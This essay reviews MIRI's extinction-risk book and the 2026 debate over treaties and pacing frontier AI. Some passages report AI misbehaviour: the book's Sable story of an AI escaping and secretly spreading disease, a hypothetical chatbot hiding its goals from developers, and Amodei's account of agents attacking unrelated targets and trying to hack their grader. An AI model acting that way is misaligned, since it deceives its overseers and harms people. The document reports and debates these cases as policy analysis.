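*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025), its central metaphor compares training an AI to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but it worked by giving them drives such as hunger, lust and the desire for status. These drives do not reliably lead to reproduction, and people now use contraception and join monasteries.

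Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AIs goals that their developers didn't intend. They imagine a company that trains a chatbot to keep users engaged. Once the chatbot is powerful enough, it might prefer artificial conversation partners of its own design, or strings of nonsense that happen to satisfy whatever it has learned to seek. Until then, it would say it wanted good conversations with humans, because saying so would keep the company happy.

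The middle of the book tells a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its developer and secretly releases a disease that causes cancer. People then give it more and more computing power to search for cures. Alexander found the story needlessly dramatic. It depends on an invented technique that turns a single AI from safe to dangerous very quickly, whereas moderates expect many competing systems to improve gradually. He thought that if Yudkowsky and Soares considered such a jump likely, it was their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have defended it properly.

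### The proposed treaty

The book calls for an international ban on further AI progress. Two months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full draft of such a treaty for MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that enforced four kinds of rule:

- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. People could keep using existing models.
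- **Chips.** The coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones. Only monitored facilities could hold more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- **Research.** States would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.
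- **Enforcement.** The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and could go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

The other rules depend on the ban on research, though it looks the most extreme. Better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need 10²² in a little over four years. Without the ban, the limits on computing would have to keep falling until inspectors were monitoring home computers.

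To persuade people who don't share MIRI's estimate, Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that a halt would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and war. If a halt removes 60% of a 10% risk, it passes the test for support for anyone who thinks extinction would be more than about 17 times as bad as the halt, as plenty of people would.

But a moderate would compare the halt with less disruptive ways to reduce the same risk, rather than with doing nothing. Scher and colleagues reply that regulators cannot safely license superintelligence because nobody knows how to align it, and that a five-year pause might be too short. Their case against the alternatives therefore relies on a fairly pessimistic view of alignment after all. They also concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages,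 beginning with transparency and confidence-building between countries.

### Quarrels with allies

Critics say MIRI's approach treats people with lower estimates of the risk as accomplices. In 2026 Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued on X that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do good through quantitative reasoning, had supplied early money and talent to two leading AI companies. He accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a group of people around Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, of playing down their worries to gain influence.

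Alexander answered that these people had been open about their fears. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Open Philanthropy, had put the chance of doom at 50% on his blog, and Amodei had spoken of a 25% chance that things would go really badly. They did not believe that every plan except a pause was hopeless, so they had not said so. Alexander supported the campaign for a pause in theory, but he feared that its leaders would use any help he gave them to attack other safety advocates.

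Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who knew many of the people involved, thought Bensinger and Alexander had both misdescribed them. He criticised Bensinger's post more harshly, but he also thought MIRI used very little of its influence against other advocates. Bensinger apologised for making his criticism sound harsher and broader than he had meant. Alexander withdrew his claim that undermining effective altruists was MIRI's strategy and narrowed his complaint to the protest group PauseAI and a few individuals.

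Their exchange shows that the campaign can alienate allies, since a sympathetic and influential writer became reluctant to help. Much of this harm seems avoidable, because Bensinger could have stated MIRI's estimate of the danger without guessing at other people's motives. MIRI's strategy makes that harder, though. One of its reasons for being blunt is that staff elsewhere say less in public than they believe, and people who sincerely hold lower estimates are likely to hear that as an accusation.

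Critics also complain that MIRI dismisses moderate measures as useless. Alexander writes in his review that MIRI sees them as like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Collier, in her Asterisk review *More Was Possible*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares liken more optimistic researchers to alchemists. She worries about superintelligence herself, but she reports that mainstream safety organisations think MIRI rejects valuable work in favour of policies that nobody could implement and that would wreck the global economy.

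Collier traces the disagreement to whether AI will change gradually. If each generation of systems resembles the last, researchers can learn from the weaker ones and will have more than one chance to get alignment right. If one system suddenly becomes superintelligent, they may have learned little from working on its predecessors. She thinks the book's argument depends on this sudden jump but barely defends it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on a sudden jump. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports him. It interprets MIRI's argument as being that an AI with the wrong goals will eventually outsmart people, whether that takes a day or a hundred years.

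A slow change would make moderate measures far more useful, even if Yudkowsky is right that it could still end in catastrophe. This matters to a coalition because its members mostly argue about which measures to take. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* disagrees with MIRI on this point and calls for putting most of the effort into the many opportunities to reduce risk before superintelligence arrives.

MIRI's formal proposals are less dismissive than its book. The off-switch and the early stages of the treaty are moderate requests. But alignment researchers at AI companies are likely to notice first that the book compares them to alchemists.

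### Failed predictions and hostile critics

In the Guardian, Shariatmadari (2025, *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*) recalled that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but added that a serial doom-monger can still be right. A legislator with ten minutes for the subject may not allow for that possibility, and may also doubt anyone who seems to be in the same camp.

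*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a conditional with no date, so a decade without catastrophe would not refute it. Other advocates therefore don't risk being embarrassed by a missed deadline. But the lack of a date also makes the claim hard to test, which was Heidy Khlaaf's objection to estimates of extinction risk in general.

Poor arguments can do damage, as poor predictions can. Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, subtitled "The cause of AI safety deserves better than this", criticizes the book for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want things. When reposting the review, the reviewer acknowledged newer results from Anthropic suggesting that AI might be starting to do so.

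Opponents can also use what the most extreme advocates say to attack everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcing a treaty could require military strikes on a rogue state's data centres, even if that state threatened nuclear retaliation. Alexander sees this as the usual logic of arms control, but he says hostile critics delight in presenting it as a plan to start nuclear wars. He would have covered it in a sentence, but their book gives it prominence.

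In his exchange with Bensinger, Alexander said that readers often told him they had dismissed AI risk after encountering MIRI and had come back to it through his writing. He suspected that Amodei wrote awkwardly about the danger partly to show that he was not one of "those MIRI people". Shlegeris doubted this because he thought most of Amodei's audience had never heard of MIRI and found catastrophe implausible. Both were relying on their own impressions, and Alexander's readers are not a random sample.

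Listeners may also use the disagreement as an excuse to ignore both sides. The LessWrong post argues that MIRI has to say alignment will almost certainly fail, while researchers who want support for alignment work have to say it can succeed. Outsiders then see each side as discrediting the other.

### Despair and violence

People who believe that extinction is nearly certain may give up. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, opens with Yudkowsky's April Fool's Day 2022 post, which announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy and said it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment. MIRI's later campaign at least gives frightened readers something to demand, and the book asks people to vote and to talk to people they know about AI.

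Violence is a more serious worry. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack.

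Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad movement to channel people's anger into politics. But it also points out that climate activists have described an existential threat for decades without provoking as much violence as one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. A single attack cannot show how the message affected the man accused of carrying it out.

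Fear of violence can split a coalition even when nobody is hurt. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

Sherman and other organisers now want to recruit people who are worried about their jobs, their children or a data centre nearby, and to raise the risk of extinction later. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will write AI laws for whichever constituencies show up. The policy writer Anton Leicht fears that such a broad movement would drop extinction from its demands and damage the credibility of experts. Like MIRI, the organisers are appealing to the public, but people can support their message while believing much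 less about AI.

### The case for speaking frankly

Bensinger's main reply to such criticism is that softened messages mislead people. Society relies on specialists to say roughly what they think, and when they soften their statements for complicated strategic reasons, outsiders can no longer tell how worried they are. This matters in practice for a coalition, because members who oppose a halt may feel deceived if they find out that a sponsor who presented a transparency law as an end in itself was hoping for a halt.

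MIRI adds that officials can tell when someone is playing politics with them. This is plausible, but MIRI offers no evidence for it. Even if it is true, an official who hears one expert put the risk at 95% and another at 10% can tell that both are sincere and still not know whom to believe.

Alexander noticed that moderates and MIRI both sincerely believe their own message and also happen to think it is better public relations. This is a reason to distrust both sides about what persuades people. Alexander himself misjudged this years ago, when he gently doubted whether Yudkowsky should spend his time on Harry Potter fan fiction. The fan fiction then drew many talented students into AI safety.

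Another defence of frankness is that a drastic demand makes a modest one look reasonable. A senator who has just heard a proposal to shut down the industry might find a reporting requirement mild. Researchers have tested this idea in other movements.

### Radical groups and their moderate neighbours

Sociologists call the extreme wing of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments in the United States, one on animal rights with 1,116 participants and one on climate change with 1,656. Participants read about one group and then about a moderate group, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied whether the first group had a radical agenda, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year, and whether it used radical tactics, such as damaging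 property.

The table gives average support for the moderate group.

| The other group | Animal rights, 7-point scale | Climate, 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate agenda, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical agenda, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate agenda, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical agenda, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, averaged over both agendas. Each gain is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. A radical agenda made no statistically detectable difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. Radical tactics and radical agendas both reduced support for the radical groups themselves.

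MIRI has a radical agenda and conventional tactics. It writes books and gives interviews, and in its 2024 strategy it ruled out investing in protests. It therefore belongs in the second row, where the experiments give little reason to expect its demands to either help or hurt moderates. No safety organisation should want to see the tactics that did help, which in the climate experiment included throwing stones at employees' cars.

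The experiments also left out opponents who try to convince the public that the radicals and moderates are one group, as a politician does by calling every supporter of an AI bill a doomer. Simpson and colleagues expect such efforts to weaken the benefit and perhaps reverse it. Their participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast stronger than in real life.

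### Tests of messages about AI

Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that they distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms such as bias or about AI's benefits, and the rest read nothing.

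The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the second study, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest study, that rating rose by 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

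This is good evidence that worrying about extinction doesn't stop readers from worrying about bias. It is weaker evidence about politics, where a committee can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that the experiments don't show how extinction warnings affect institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants also read ordinary headlines in 2024, rather than a demand to shut down an industry.

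A message that doesn't distract people may still fail to recruit them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports message tests with 1,063 respondents, in which messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. These results support the organisers in Transformer's article over MIRI, at least for a first appeal to the general public.

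Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes dial tests, in which people register their reactions while they listen to a message. In the first round, respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The script tried to make them worry by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If people more widely support such policies regardless of worry, a coalition can win support for modest measures without winning the argument about extinction. But a halt lasting decades would be hard to justify to someone who expects no catastrophe.

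One small study tested MIRI's own message at a Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares gave a talk about the book, followed by a two-sided conversation and questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) matched surveys that 89 people completed before and after. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority.

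The attendees had chosen to come to an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and there was no comparison group. For contrast, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates in which about 40% agreed with the same sentence about global priority, but the surveys were two years apart and AI advanced a great deal in between. The event suggests that a willing audience can hear the blunt message, come away with a very high estimate of the risk and still call for action, which is some evidence against the worry that the message leads to despair.

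### The audiences that nobody tested

None of these studies measures how pessimistic messages affect AI experts, legislators or company staff, whose support a coalition needs most. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found only one earlier study of American policymakers' opinions on AI. Both studies surveyed officials' opinions but did not test which arguments changed their minds.

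Results from the public may not apply to these groups. An engineer at Anthropic already knows who MIRI is and has heard it call her work futile. A senator's aide has to consider donors, party leaders and the next campaign advertisement. Either might react much more strongly, favorably or unfavorably, than an online participant who reads five headlines. Senator Bernie Sanders visited MIRI's offices in February 2026 to talk to Yudkowsky and Soares, so the blunt message has not alienated everyone in Congress. But Sanders already distrusted powerful companies, so his visit is weak evidence of how the other 99 senators would react.

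Researchers could test this by randomly assigning legislative staff to hear MIRI's case, a moderate's case, or both. They would then ask each group whether it supports a transparency rule and whether it supports a halt, because a briefing might raise support for one and lower it for the other.

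## The 2026 calls for the means to slow AI development

MIRI wants governments to shut down frontier AI development, and few people at AI companies have publicly agreed. In July 2026, however, more than a thousand company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to help develop the means for pacing, which is deliberately slowing or timing frontier development across companies or countries. They did not ask anyone to slow down, but any orderly shutdown would also need these means. Within four months, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had made more demanding proposals.

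### What the employees asked for

The signatories wrote that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". But competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down, and nobody has the tools to slow all frontier AI development at once. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

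For this request to lead to a slowdown, the US government would have to support the effort, the effort would have to produce something that works, and somebody would have to decide to use it. The signatories did not say who would decide, or what sign of danger would justify using it. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the request was not a call to stop, and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both officially endorsed it.

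The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, divides the letter into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and building the option to pace AI development is a good way to address those risks. People can doubt the claim about timing and still want the option, as long as building it takes few resources.

On the day of release, 1,134 people had signed. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list, lists 533 of them as working at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and 267 as anonymous. The named signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave the 70% estimate of extinction risk, signed the same text as Dean Ball, who had criticized the 2025 call for a prohibition and had since joined OpenAI.

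### What the signatories wanted

Seventy of the signatories left public comments, and some wanted a slowdown soon. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that didn't include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, and that preparing for one was prudent.

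Other signatories did not expect the tools to be used. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, described deliberate pacing as heavy-handed and possibly extreme, and wrote that "we may never need it". Danny Sawyer of Google expected any attempt at pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he would rather people planned it carefully than improvised it in a crisis.

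Several signatories attached conditions. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, complained that many proposals for a pause would put AI under the control of a few people, and hoped that starting early would produce a better mechanism. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately, partly to protect workers and the environment. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, took slowing down to mean moving more of the industry's capabilities into safety research, not doing less research.

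"Pacing" can therefore mean anything from Atwood's change of priorities to Carroll's indefinite ban. The letter resembles one of Critch's conflationary alliances in this respect, but Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement seems the better description because at least some of the signatories knew what they were leaving unresolved. The comments were public, and Song distinguished building the capacity from deciding whether to use it. Only about 6% of the signatories commented, so the comments show the range of their views but not how many people held each one.

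### Why an option is easier to support than its use

In the invented example from earlier, a halt is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 50%. Suppose governments have the tools for a halt, and a warning sign appears in 80% of dangerous worlds and 10% of safe ones.

Someone who thinks alignment is easy starts at 1%. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises this to about 7%, so they would leave the tools unused. The warning raises the moderate's estimate from 20% to 67%, so they would order a halt. The pessimist starts at 90% and would order a halt with or without the warning, because their estimate would still be 67% if none came. The table shows what the option is worth to each of them, before the cost of building it, depending on who controls it.

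| View | Optimist controls it | Moderate controls it | Pessimist controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | −2.7 | −29.4 |
| Moderate | 0 | +2.4 | −18 |
| Near-impossible | 0 | +21.3 | +24 |

Nobody loses from having an option they control, because they can decline to use it. A statement that doesn't say who will decide whether to slow down lets each signatory imagine someone who shares their judgment. Sawyer can picture careful experts who never find a slowdown necessary, while Clyde can picture negotiators who start one next year. The coalition would probably lose some members if it named the decision-maker.

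The example also shows why a committed optimist or pessimist might refuse to sign. An optimist who expects governments to use any power they acquire should oppose even building the tools. A pessimist gains nothing from tools controlled by people who will never be worried enough to use them, and may prefer to put the effort into demanding a halt.

### Amodei's September essay

Anthropic had suggested the option before the employees did. In June 2026 it published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how AI was speeding up its own development. The company said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (quoted by the blogger manton, 2026, in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*). Scientific American reported that Anthropic gave few specifics but pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model.

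Amodei had earlier wanted the option to slow AI development. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for using it, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. His second was the Hugging Face hack in July.

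Amodei compared OpenAI's agents to a fanatically devoted collective. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them, but the damage was minimal. Anderson Morris reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development* that Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three companies' systems, disclosed another case in September. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

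He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are much more instructive, and he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. This is the moderate view of alignment, in which researchers can make good use of extra time. MIRI, by contrast, expects that even a five-year pause might be too short.

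Under Amodei's plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, and he insisted that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

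Sam Altman agreed the same day. He later said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work has significant costs (ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), an Associated Press report). Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right and reposted a warning he had made in 2023. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details needed work.

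Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, although his chief scientist at Meta had signed the July statement, as had Song. People at the same company could therefore support having the option to slow down while their chief executive rejected using it.

### The proposals of 30 November

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the demand became an outline for federal legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary, describes its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

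- Companies would assess risks before training a new frontier model and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would publish serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
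- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Models that reached certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could block their training or deployment.

Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. His proposal is consistent with this because a regulator would stop only a model that failed to meet the standard. The proposal resembles the conditional commitment that Anthropic had dropped in February, but the government would enforce it on every frontier developer. The waiting period, by contrast, would apply even if nobody had found anything wrong with the model.

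A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wanted developers to demonstrate safeguards at each capability threshold, and they also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits could rise as safety techniques improved and as people themselves became more capable.

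They proposed measuring capability with perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower number is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, a Spanish comparison of the two proposals, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the measure is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because the company calculates them on its own internal code.

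Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. This gives people who think alignment is easy a reason to support a limit on capability, so their limit appeals to a wider coalition than most such restrictions. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Their position is close to the two conditions in the 2025 statement, safety and public support. But its signatories wanted a prohibition until both conditions were met, while OpenAI wants to continue until it reaches a threshold that nobody has set.

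According to Diario TI, the proposals differ mainly in who decides. Amodei would give that power to public authorities under a law. OpenAI would rely on standards agreed among companies, but doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke them. Altman called OpenAI's proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Leaving the decision-maker unnamed should make OpenAI's proposal easier for other companies to accept, for the same reason it helped the employees' letter.

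### Objections about difficulty, China, market power and motive

President Trump rejected slowing AI development. In September, Axios reported that he thinks the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Others objected for more specific reasons, and what might win them over depends on their reasons.

Some critics accept the danger but doubt that anyone can control the pace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, a response to the June essay, argues that Anthropic understated both the risks and the "extraordinary barriers" to controlling the technology. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, warned that rules covering only public models could push the most advanced capabilities into private systems. Amodei's outline partly addresses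 this concern by covering internal use. Doubts about controlling the pace are the easiest objection to reconcile with the employees' request, because the difficulty is a reason to start developing the tools early.

Better tools do less to answer the objection about China. Amodei said that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. Two 90-day waiting periods could use up half or all of it, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

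Amodei wants to extend the lead through export controls on chips while seeking a safety agreement with China. These aims could conflict, since a government trying to deny China chips may find it harder to negotiate with Beijing. Leo McKee-Reid, who co-founded an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that China is also concerned about existential risk and that giving up on international policy early was "a loser attitude". Trump's record is mixed, because the White House also took steps towards an incident hotline with China, a move Amodei praised.

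People who worry about market power ask who will set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public, and he did not want the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's November outline partly meets this objection because it relies on law. The objection applies much more strongly to OpenAI's plan for standards agreed among companies.

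Other critics doubt that the companies are sincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that he did not think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down. The blogger manton found it convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in to suggest that its competitors pause. This suspicion is reasonable, but the waiting period does little to support it. The wait would apply to companies whose new models were much more capable than earlier ones, so it would hold back a leader more than a follower. Mandatory audits give more reason for suspicion, since a rich company can afford them more easily.

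A coalition can support a law Amodei proposes without settling whether he is sincere, but it needs someone outside the industry to check whether the details favour Anthropic.

### The complaint that pacing is too little

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei's proposal to mean slowing to 50 km/h, even though the driver needed to stop. After the November essay, he decided that 85 km/h was more accurate.

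His main target was Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait before a new model helps to build the next. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude models to reach the capabilities he fears. Six 14-day waits would then total 84 days, while the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would total about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two he said would greatly reduce the risk. The true gain would probably be smaller, because companies could keep using older models to improve their next one while they waited.

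The legal version is therefore a substantial measure for someone with a moderate view, while the voluntary one is mostly a trial. Neither would satisfy Häggström, who wants AI development to stop. WPXI reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This also gives his complaint some support, because a law that halved the rate would only return it to the pace of 2025.

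In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei about alignment itself. He thinks Amodei asserts without argument that careful companies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. The answer would show whether Amodei mainly objects to a unilateral pause, which diplomacy might solve, or disagrees with the pessimists about the goal.

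Mowshowitz still supports several of the proposals, including independent audits of risk reports, but he worries that companies could game the reports and that the audits would lack enforcement power. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates an international deal with China. He argued on social media that people should stop letting the AI industry set the terms of the debate. He objects that if the companies define what counts as a serious slowdown, a halt may never be considered.

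### What widened support

At first, argument and the acceleration that company staff could see at work seem to have influenced people more than the incidents did. Anthropic suggested the option to slow down in June, before the July hack, and the employees based their statement on the automation of AI research.

The hack mattered more to the next step, since Amodei gave it as one of his two reasons for moving from the option of slowing down to an actual slowdown. It could also persuade people who think alignment is easy, because they could see it as a security failure and still want companies to spend more time on containment. There is less evidence that it led more employees to sign the letter. Their list had grown by only about 15% when IFP counted more than 1,300 names, though that may be because people had stopped hearing about the letter.

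Commercial interest helps explain why companies want everyone to slow down together. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI often made safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A company that already slows down for safety gains from a rule that makes its rivals do the same. But the companies were also competing in October 2025, when none of their chief executives signed the call for prohibition, so competition alone cannot explain the change. The incidents made it riskier not to be cautious, which gave the companies a new reason to want common rules.

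The midterm elections came too late to explain the July letter or the September essay, but they may explain why Amodei published an outline of a law within four weeks of the vote. The Business Times reported that sweeping Democratic victories and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely. A company that expects Congress to act has good reason to propose its own text first, whatever it believes about alignment.

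### Congress at the end of 2026

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. At the end of November, there was still no federal law setting safety rules for frontier developers.

The strongest bill was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a new Cabinet-level agency. After the midterms, Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to pursue the ban and the pause, and Representative Yassamin Ansari argued that Congress could not wait until 2027. Trump could veto either measure, and overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

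Amodei's outline falls between this bill and June's draft Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence, even if they comply with the new rules. Safety advocates could then support a federal law without giving up stronger state laws, but the industry wouldn't get a single set of rules for the whole country, which is one of its main reasons to accept a federal law.

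The measures closest to passing were about chips. In early December, lawmakers were negotiating whether to add three export-control bills to the annual defence legislation, which Congress had to pass before the end of the year. The bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, restrict the chipmaking equipment that China can buy, and ban sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Anthropic and OpenAI supported all three bills, none of which would require an American developer to slow down.

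## Leave the AI companies or stay: a dispute among people who want a pause

At the end of 2026, American law still did not require any developer to slow down. People who wanted a global pause disagreed about what careful companies and their staff should do in the meantime. That autumn Scott Alexander published "Against SURA", an essay against a strategy he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander wants a global pause, but he thinks urging the most careful people to stop alone would make things worse if no pause came.

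### Two families of plan

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's long reply of 2 November, Alexander sorts strategies into two types. Plan A is to work for a global pause in AI development. It combines several plans from *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*. Plan C covers everything else, in which the race continues and people try to make it end well.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, breaks Plan C into steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). First, companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't. Then, when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

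Buterin criticizes the plan, but Alexander has confirmed part of this description. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander writes that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is for the companies most concerned about alignment to work out a pause among themselves. Plan C can therefore include a pause too, but it would come late and cover only a few companies.

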